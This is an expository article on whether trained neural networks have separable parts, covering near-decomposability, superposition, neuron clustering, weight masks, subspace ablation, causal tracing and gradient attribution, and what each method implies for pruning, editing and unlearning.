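# Modularity and the Side Effects of Pruning and Editing Neural Networks

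## What makes a part of a network separable or coupled

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Nobody decides beforehand which weights will serve grammar and which will serve geography. After training, people often want to change one thing about a network and leave the rest alone. They may want to delete weights so that it runs on a cheaper machine, correct an outdated fact, or remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Some of these changes have only the intended effect, while others damage abilities that seem unrelated to the target. The outcome depends on how the network's functions are spread over its parts.

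### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, considered this question for complex systems in general, from molecules to business firms. He imagined a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, walls between rooms that insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

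Heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j at a rate r_ij per degree of temperature difference between them. If the cubicles are grouped by room, the large entries of the matrix of these rates all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable". Over short periods each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate.

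Weakly coupled parts behave differently in the short run and the long run because small leaks between them add up. If a fraction ε of a disturbance passes from one part to another at each step, roughly tε has passed after t steps, so a leak of 0.1% per step lets through about 5% in fifty steps. A deep network is also a long series of steps, so a weak link between two functions in every layer may matter more by the last layer than it does in any one layer.

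Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable ones, though how few depends on the choice of ε. He also thought them common in nature, because systems with stable sub-assemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, each building watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles stable groups of ten. The other has to start again whenever the telephone rings, and if there is a 1% chance of a call with each part he adds, he needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This argument may not carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and the usual training objective doesn't reward parts that someone could later remove. Whether a trained network is nearly decomposable therefore has to be measured.

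### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input, computes something and adds the result back to the stream. So the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting values and everything that earlier layers have added.

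Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. An MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream. Each number that enters the second matrix is the activation of one neuron. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP with many separate ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

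The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same, so researchers say the stream has no privileged basis. The meaningful units are directions (weighted combinations of coordinates) and subspaces (sets of directions). An attention head works in a fairly small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. But the stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons lie upstream as there are dimensions to carry their output.

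### Terms for changing a part

A component is any part of a network that can be changed on its own: a weight, a neuron, a head, a layer, an expert, or a direction in activation space. A module is a set of components that carries out one function and can be removed without impairing other functions. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines modularity as decomposability into subnetworks based on connectivity patterns. Connectivity is not enough for the definition used here, because a group of neurons can have dense connections within it and sparse ones to the rest of the network and still serve several functions. Components are coupled when the effect of changing one depends on the state of another.

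Ablation switches off a component or replaces its output to see what changes, and the component can be restored afterwards. Pruning permanently removes weights or larger components. Editing changes weights so that the model gives a new answer on a chosen matter. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability, usually using a forget set (examples of what the model should lose) and a retain set (examples of what it should keep). Localisation identifies which components carry a function. A side effect is any unintended change in behaviour after a removal or an edit.

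The standard test of whether two functions are separable is double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain damage. It requires that removing part 1 impairs function A but not B, and that removing part 2 impairs B but not A. The first result alone is weak evidence, because A may just be the harder task, which damage anywhere would impair before B. The second result rules out that explanation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard in neuroscience, but observe that researchers often use a proxy instead, testing whether single neurons respond more to one function than to another.

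### A two-unit example

The proxy can fail even in a network with two hidden units. Suppose function A is the network's readout of one unit's value, h1, and function B is its readout of the other's, h2. Setting h1 to zero removes A and leaves B intact. Setting h2 to zero does the reverse, so zeroing the units one at a time produces a double dissociation.

Now store the same information as

u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and v = (h1 − h2)/√2,

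and let the readouts recover what they need: A = (u + v)/√2 and B = (u − v)/√2. Both functions work exactly as before. But deleting u now turns A into (h1 − h2)/2 and B into (h2 − h1)/2. Each function keeps half of its own signal and picks up half of the other's with the sign reversed.

| Deletion | A becomes | B becomes | A and B when h1 = 3, h2 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | h1 | h2 | 3 and 1 |
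| unit u | (h1 − h2)/2 | (h2 − h1)/2 | 1 and −1 |
| unit v | (h1 + h2)/2 | (h1 + h2)/2 | 2 and 2 |
| direction (u + v)/√2 | 0 | h2 | 0 and 1 |

The deletion in the last row keeps both units and subtracts the component of (u, v) along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The amount along d is (u + v)/√2, which is h1. Subtracting it leaves (h2/√2, −h2/√2), so readout A gets zero and readout B gets h2. To make the deletion permanent, an engineer multiplies the matrix that feeds u and v by I − ddᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This changes the incoming weights of both units, so a method that can only switch whole units off cannot do it.

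The modules in the second network are "rotated off the coordinate axes", as Saha and colleagues put it. They distinguish three kinds of modularity. In unit-level modularity, separate neurons carry the two functions. In orthogonal modularity, a rotation is enough to separate the functions. In linear modularity, separating them takes an invertible linear map that may also stretch and skew the space. They report double dissociations between subspaces in small recurrent networks that show no double dissociations between single units. A network may therefore have modules even if none of its neurons is specialised.

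### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Nothing in the residual stream discourages a network from storing features (properties of the input that it represents) along directions that don't match individual coordinates. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons, though often they don't. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for the name of a city in one text and for a date or a piece of program code in another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models.

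*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows two ways this can happen. The features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes, as in the two-unit example. Or they may not be at right angles to one another, a condition called superposition, which is unavoidable once a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

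In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, in very small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, meaning nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept more than two and tolerated interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Sparse features are rarely active together, so interference seldom causes much error, and the ReLU filters some of it out. The researchers wrote that it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

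Superposition makes deletion harder than rotation does. Suppose three features lie in a plane along unit vectors a, b and c, 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −1/2. If we project out direction a, a readout along b returns 1 − (a·b)² = 3/4 of its former value when feature b is active on its own, and the same is true of feature c. Because a = −(b + c), any linear operation that leaves b and c unchanged also leaves a unchanged, so no linear method can remove a without affecting the other two.

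The same sum works for any number of features. With unit vectors w_i, deleting the direction of feature i costs the other features a total of Σ(w_i·w_j)², added up over every j other than i. This connects with what Scherlis and colleagues call the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that the network spends on it:

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

For unit vectors, the total side effect is 1/C_i − 1, so a feature with a whole dimension to itself has no side effect on the others. With three features in the plane, each has capacity 2/3 and a total side effect of 1/2, a quarter on each of the other two. In their toy model, the most important features get a full dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats rare features as the natural candidates for superposition. If large models follow the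 same pattern, specialised knowledge that seldom comes up in training, which is often what people most want to remove, is also the most likely to share its directions with something else.

Even when two functions occupy separate subspaces, the same components may compute both. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces, but a single head could contribute to the updates of more than one factor. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found something similar in three forms of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The form with the most concentrated encoding in the residual stream had no attention head specific to it.

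An attention head may not be the natural unit. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits single heads into directions and finds different functions in the same head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weights without regard to head boundaries. Most of the resulting pieces of the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, have some weight in every head, but the paper treats this as only weak evidence that the computation itself is distributed. MLP layers seem to be shared more heavily across tasks than attention heads are. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) compared the sets of components behind different tasks, MLP layers made up the vast majority of the components the sets shared, and attention heads appeared mainly among those specific to one task.

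### Measuring interaction

Coupling between two components has a simple measure. Let D(a) be the damage to some function from removing component a, and D(a,b) the damage from removing a and b together. The interaction is

I(a,b) = D(a,b) − D(a) − D(b).

| Relation between a and b | D(a) | D(b) | D(a,b) | I(a,b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| each contributes half of the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
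| either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the function needs both, as links in a chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction between two parts is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone. Zero means that the damages add. A positive value means that the parts back each other up, and a negative value means that they belong to the same chain, so once one is removed, removing the other does no further damage. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes much the same three cases as ADDER, OR and AND logic gates, respectively.

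For small changes, the formula is directly linked to Simon's matrix. Let δ be a change to the network, g the vector of first derivatives of the damage and H the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order, the damage is gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ. The damage from two changes δ_a and δ_b made together, minus the damage from each alone, is then δ_aᵀHδ_b. If the large entries of H lie in blocks and the rest are very small, changes in different blocks hardly interact, and the network is nearly decomposable with respect to this function. However, deleting a component is not a small change. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which estimates interactions from second derivatives, does not assume that local results hold for a full intervention in a transformer.

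*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. The model had to complete a date range with a year later than the starting year, and the paper measured the gap between its scores for valid and invalid endings. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the gap by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, a positive interaction, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. Other pairs of early MLP layers had negative interactions, as would happen if one layer depended on the other's output.

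The sign of the interaction I depends on the scale used to measure the damage D. Suppose that a model gives the right answer with probability 1, that removing a halves this probability, and that removing b independently halves it again. Measured in probability, the damage is 0.5 for each component alone and 0.75 for the pair, so I = −0.25, which makes the two look like parts of a chain. Measured in log-probability, the damage is log 2 for each and 2 log 2 for the pair, so I = 0. Terminology also varies. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model for cell biology, uses "redundancy" for joint damage smaller than the sum of the separate damages. That is a negative I, whereas two components that back each other up have a positive I.

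### How a change spreads

Changing one component can affect other functions through shared units, through later components that depend on the changed one, and through backup components that temporarily hide the damage. When units are shared, the harm is immediate, as when deleting u damaged B. Choosing a better direction eliminates this harm if the features are only rotated, but can only reduce it if they are in superposition.

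Two layers of a transformer can be directly coupled even when many others lie between them. If one layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix W_O and a later layer reads from it through a matrix W_I, Elhage and colleagues (2021) call the product W_I·W_O the "virtual weights" connecting them. When this product is zero, the later layer receives nothing directly from the earlier one, and a deletion in the earlier layer can reach it only through a third component. When the product is not zero, the deletion gives the later layer inputs unlike those it had in training, and its errors go back into the stream for every layer after it. Even a zero product does not completely isolate the later layer, because transformers rescale the whole stream before each layer reads it, and removing any large contribution changes the scale of everything else.

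Backup components can make a removal look harmless. After an ablation, later components may make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing a group of heads in GPT-2 small together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. An engineer who scores components one at a time may find that two of them each look dispensable, prune both, and lose the function. Someone who wants to eliminate the function may remove only one of them and find that the model can still perform it.

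## Measuring whether a trained network has separable parts

Before removing anything from a trained network, an engineer would like to know whether it has removable parts. Researchers have looked for such parts by clustering neurons according to the weights between them, searching for the weights that a given task needs, and searching for subspaces of the activations. These methods can give different results for the same network, and finding parts with one method doesn't justify every kind of deletion.

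### Clustering neurons by their connections

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if there is a non-zero weight between them. The strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group of neurons, vol(X), is the sum of their degrees. If we divide the network into k groups X_1, ..., X_k, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

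n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i),

where W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group i. The n-cut divided by k is roughly the share of a group's edge strength that crosses its boundary.

The two-unit network described earlier shows that a high n-cut doesn't rule out modules that are spread across neurons. In its original form, h1 connects only to readout A and h2 only to readout B, so grouping each unit with its readout gives an n-cut of 0. In the rotated form, u and v each connect to both readouts with weights of size 1/√2. The best division into two groups then has an n-cut of 1, with half of the edge strength crossing the boundary. But the two functions are exactly as separable as before, as long as we delete a direction instead of a unit.

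Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is intractable for large graphs, so the researchers used an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives every neuron k coordinates, and then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. Strongly connected neurons tend to be grouped together because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes little across strong edges. Much the same mathematics describes Simon's building, where temperature differences between rooms take the longest to even out.

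*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested small image classifiers that had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 90% of their weights pruned. Because any uneven set of weights produces some clustering by chance, the researchers compared each network with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. A network with a lower n-cut than all 320 copies is more clustered than about 99.7% of random networks with the same sparsity and distribution of weights.

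All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) passed this test, as did seven of the ten trained on MNIST (handwritten digits). Only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) passed, and five were less clustered than all their shuffled copies. With dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, all the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST networks passed, as did nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks.

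These differences are statistically clear but mostly small. With four clusters, the MNIST networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled copies. This means that about 50% of the edge strength crossed cluster boundaries in the trained networks and 51% in the shuffled copies. The largest gap was for Fashion-MNIST networks trained with dropout, at 43% compared with 50%. The researchers called the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

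The clustering seems to come from learning and not just from running the training algorithm. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which they could not memorise, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout could memorise the set, and each of the ten was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies.

### What the later clustering papers changed

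The 2020 paper now carries a notice that two later papers supersede it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes absolute clusterability (a low n-cut) from relative clusterability (a lower n-cut than shuffled copies of the network have). It also extends the method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Six large networks that others had trained on the ImageNet photograph collection were all relatively clusterable.

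Other results were mixed. Pruning did not increase the relative clusterability of small convolutional networks. Mid-sized convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were typically not relatively clusterable unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had n-cuts near zero, but apparently only because a few neurons were disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks. Nearly all of the pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were significantly clustered with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none were with 2.

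Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, the two images always belonged to the same class. In the other, the classes were unrelated and the network had to add the two class numbers, so it could usefully process each image separately. The second group of networks was more clusterable relative to shuffled copies, but its n-cuts were no lower.

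None of this shows what the clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) switched off a cluster's neurons in one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off each of 19 random groups of the same size in that layer. In VGG-16, an ImageNet network, switching off a cluster did on average roughly 10% to 50% more damage than switching off a random group, depending on the clustering method. In ResNet-18, unusually many clusters were highly damaging to switch off, but the average damage was slightly less than for a random group.

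They also measured how unevenly the damage fell on different image classes. Removing a module for recognising dogs would impair recognition of dogs but not of lorries. Almost no combination of network and clustering method showed such an effect, and in many of them, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group of neurons did. A single synthetic image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, so the neurons in a cluster probably detect related visual features that many classes need. Clustering can therefore suggest groups of neurons worth testing, but deleting a cluster to remove one class would probably damage most of the others.

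### Searching for the weights that a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They took a trained network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that keeps only the weights needed for a chosen task. Each weight w_i gets an adjustable number l_i, and the probability of keeping the weight is σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)), which starts at 0.9. At each step, the algorithm draws b_i = 1 (keep) or b_i = 0 (remove) with that probability and runs the network with weights w_i·b_i. It then adjusts the l_i to reduce

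task error + α Σ_i l_i,

where α sets how strongly the second term pushes towards removal. A weight survives only if removing it would raise the error by more than the penalty saves. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask has to be all-or-nothing because one with intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

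The method masks weights rather than neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron along different weights. In the rotated two-unit network, no neuron belongs to A alone, but the two weights that lead into readout A do. Cutting them removes A and leaves B intact, but this only disconnects an output, and the network still computes h1.

Csordás and colleagues tested for two properties separately. One was specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights. In their test, a network received two numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them (keeping the last two digits), with the same input and output neurons for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, which indicates some specialisation. When the researchers left a feedforward network only its addition weights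 and told it to multiply, it tended to add. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations were probably less separable.

Reuse means that a network uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. To test for reuse, the researchers trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, on separate inputs and outputs. A programmer would write one adding routine and call it twice, but the trained networks shared few weights between the sums. The researchers confirmed this by removing all the weights in the mask for one sum and testing both.

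| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a clean double dissociation between two copies of the same function. A double dissociation shows that two behaviours rely on separate parts, but those parts may do the same thing. Anyone who wanted to remove a network's ability to add would have to find every copy.

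The researchers also trained masks for CIFAR-10 classifiers on examples that left out one class, so that the mask would drop the weights that only this class needs. They kept the output layer's connections for the missing class, since cutting those would make the result trivial. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only a little on the others. When the missing class was aeroplanes, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds. These results are compatible with Hod and colleagues not finding clusters specific to one class, because the weights that only one class needs may be scattered over neurons that many classes share.

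How completely a mask captures a skill depends on the examples used to train it. On a set of school-style mathematics problems, masks trained on easy problems gave lower accuracy on hard ones, even though both follow the same rules. Removing a skill with such a mask might therefore leave behind weights used for its harder cases.

### How much structural separation is enough

Building separation into a network's wiring may also separate its functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two groups of 100 neurons. Each neuron connects to all the others in its group, and a fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections runs in each direction between the groups. Each group sees one handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise, so the groups only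 need to exchange whether each digit is odd.

They measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, Q, which is the share of connections that stay within groups minus the share expected by chance. For this network the share within groups is 1/(1 + p) and the share expected by chance is 1/2, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when the groups have every possible connection between them and approaches 0.5 as p approaches zero.

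They measured functional modularity in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer on each group to see which digit the group could recognise, trained weight masks for each digit and counted how many of the surviving weights lay in each group, and checked whether a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed. All three measures rose as the connections between groups became sparser. By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. By the mask measure, it rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4. At Q = 0.35 (p of about 0.18), there could be little or no specialisation.

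When p = 0.01, about 1% of all connections cross between the groups, whereas in the pruned image classifiers, an average of 43% to about 52% of edge strength crossed between clusters, depending on the dataset and on dropout. The comparison is rough because the networks have different designs and one figure counts connections while the other sums their strengths. But the gap is so large that having sparser connections than chance probably isn't enough to make the clusters in ordinary networks independent modules.

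### Searching for separable subspaces

Both the clustering and the masks operate on individual neurons and weights, so they can miss functions that occupy rotated directions. Saha and colleagues search for the directions themselves. They take a layer's activations h, multiply them by a matrix Q (unrelated to the modularity score above), and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res).

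The first block is meant to carry function A, the second function B, and the third everything else. They learn Q under three increasingly loose restrictions. Q must be a permutation of the neurons in the test for unit-level modularity, a rotation in the test for orthogonal modularity, and a linear map with a bounded condition number in the test for linear modularity. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any direction.

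For recurrent networks trained on known tasks, the training objective requires a linear readout from z_A to produce the right answers for task A, and one from z_B to do the same for task B. The researchers then test the result by ablation. At every time step, they apply Q, set z_A to zero, apply the inverse of Q and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on both tasks, then repeat the test with z_B.

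The double dissociation index, DDI, turns the four changes in accuracy into one number. The selective drops are the losses that each ablation causes on its own target task, and the collateral drops are the losses on the other task:

DDI = max( smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop, 0 ).

One experiment used networks that receive noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to judge. The accuracies below are averages over ten networks.

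| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| the remainder, z_res | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. (The average of the ten separate indices is 0.261.) Although the scale runs to 1, the index could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task, because there are only two possible answers and a network that guesses still scores 50%. Values from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. The last row of the table shows that the separation is incomplete, since both functions depend on something in the remainder.

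The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks. The researchers compared two tasks that share no computation, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They trained one group of networks with the softplus activation function, a smooth version of the ReLU, and another with tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

| Allowed change of axes | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
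| --- | --- | --- |
| none (separate units) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, deleting neurons could remove either task. This failed completely in the tanh networks, where even a learned reassignment of units to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation revealed a double dissociation, and a linear map revealed a stronger one. The motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, were harder to separate. Neither reordering nor rotating produced an index much above zero at any subspace size the researchers tried, and only the linear map separated the tasks.

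Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus column must therefore come from an imperfect search. This means a low index shows only that the search found no good separation, and one might still exist.

### Whether the search creates the separation it reports

Saha and colleagues learned Q with an objective that rewards putting the two tasks in different blocks, and a flexible enough map might be able to separate anything. During training, they also saved whichever version scored best on an approximation of the index. But the objective only requires each block to be sufficient for its own task. It doesn't require the network to depend on that block, and the ablation tests this dependence separately on new trials.

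Checks in their appendices show that the flexibility of the learned linear map alone doesn't produce a double dissociation in these networks. For the motion and colour networks, they replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions, and the average index fell from 0.261 to 0.0009. When they shuffled the correct answers before learning the map, it was 0.010. For pairs of tasks that share computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the index never exceeded about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings for the map.

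Vision and language models don't have two tasks with separate correct answers, so the researchers trained Q on matched examples instead. For language, they matched a sentence with one example that shared its meaning and another that shared its grammatical structure. They then checked whether the sentence's nearest neighbours in the "meaning" block shared its meaning, and whether those in the "syntax" block shared its structure. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is small by current standards. When Q could only reorder neurons, the syntax block was no better than the meaning block at finding sentences with the same structure. When Q was a linear map, the meaning block's success rate at finding them was only about 5% of the syntax block's. The vision models mostly showed a similar pattern for content and artistic style, but the separation was weak in the ResNet family.

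The paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the appendices report how ablation affects task performance only for the recurrent networks. For vision and language, the appendices add more retrieval tests and controls with random labels. The researchers name behavioural tests as the natural next step, such as removing the content block and checking whether the model can still recognise objects.

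Retrieval shows that information can be read from a subspace, but the model may not use it from there. In the paper's own experiments, the researchers used ordinary regression to find one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77) and another that did the same for colour (R² = 0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Good prediction is therefore not enough to identify a direction whose removal would impair the model's performance.

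### What each verdict permits

The condition number of Q matters when deleting a subspace permanently. Let M be the diagonal matrix with zeros for the coordinates in z_A and ones elsewhere. Deleting z_A replaces the activations h with Q⁻¹MQh, and if a single weight matrix is applied to h, an engineer can make the change permanent by multiplying that matrix by Q⁻¹MQ. Deletion never increases the norm of h if Q is a rotation, but with a general linear map it can increase the norm by a factor of up to the condition number.

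Suppose the directions for A and B are only 10 degrees apart. Removing A's direction by ordinary projection would leave a readout along B with 3% (1 − cos²10°) of its signal. A skewed deletion would keep all of B, but it would magnify some other activity in the same plane nearly sixfold (1/sin 10°). Some of the maps that Saha and colleagues learned for vision models had condition numbers of around 10,000. Basing an edit on such a map may be risky even if the map separates two functions mathematically.

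| Measured result | What an engineer can delete | What may still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters in the graph only | nothing yet | the clusters may not match any function |
| Double dissociation between weight masks | the weights that only the target needs | other copies, or weights for untested cases, may remain |
| Double dissociation between units | whole neurons | damage to functions outside the tested pair |
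| Double dissociation after a rotation | a subspace, by projection | the same, and every neuron's weights may change |
| Double dissociation only after a linear map | a subspace, by a skewed projection | the same, and magnified noise |
| Good retrieval without ablation | nothing yet | the model may not use that subspace |
| No separation at any level | neither neurons nor a direction, on this evidence | a better search might find a separation |

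The four separate accuracies can show that a removal would work even when the index is zero. Suppose task B uses everything task A uses, plus some working memory. Removing the shared part damages both tasks, so the double dissociation fails and the index is zero. But deleting the memory part can still damage B and leave A intact, which is all that someone who wants to remove B and keep A needs.

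## Locating the weights that carry a function

To change one fact or skill in a network, researchers need to know which weights carry it, but they don't need a complete map of the network's parts. They look for those weights by restoring parts of a damaged computation, computing gradients, or working out the circuit that produces an answer. Each method can identify a specific place in the network, but experiments since 2023 have cast doubt on whether that place is the best one to change. These experiments used models with at most about 9 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

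### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the researcher records the activations at every token and layer. The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer it overwrites the activation with its clean value and lets the later layers continue from there. If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, the tracing effect at that place is

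(P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect for that activation would be 0.5.

Repeating this for every token and layer, and averaging over many facts, produces a map of the network. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made such maps for four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Two were ordinary models that write one token after another. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, were masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. All four maps show an early site at the last token of the subject, mainly in the early-to-middle MLP layers,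 and a late site at the position where the model produces its answer, mainly in the attention layers near the end. The late site is expected because the answer has to be available there, so researchers usually treat the early site as the place of recall.

The maps are fairly coarse because researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. A single MLP layer adds too little to the residual stream for restoring it alone to have much effect. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time in GPT-J, which has 28, and Park and Jo restored ten.

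Causal tracing also tests something different from ablation. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back completely, but deleting one does no damage. If the answer needs both components, deleting one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. So deleting a component with a high tracing effect may not remove the answer.

### Gradient attribution

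Causal tracing needs a separate run for every place on the map. Gradient attribution estimates the importance of all of them from one forward pass and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each weight affects the error. For an MLP layer with output m, Park and Jo compute

α = Σ_h m_h · ∂log P / ∂m_h,

where P is the probability of the right answer and h runs over the coordinates of m. This is a first-order estimate of how much log P would fall if the layer's output were zero. A variant called attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations instead, which estimates the effect of swapping one for the other.

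The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of *a* and 1, where *a* is an activation that is currently 2. A small change in *a* has no effect on the score, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But setting *a* to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

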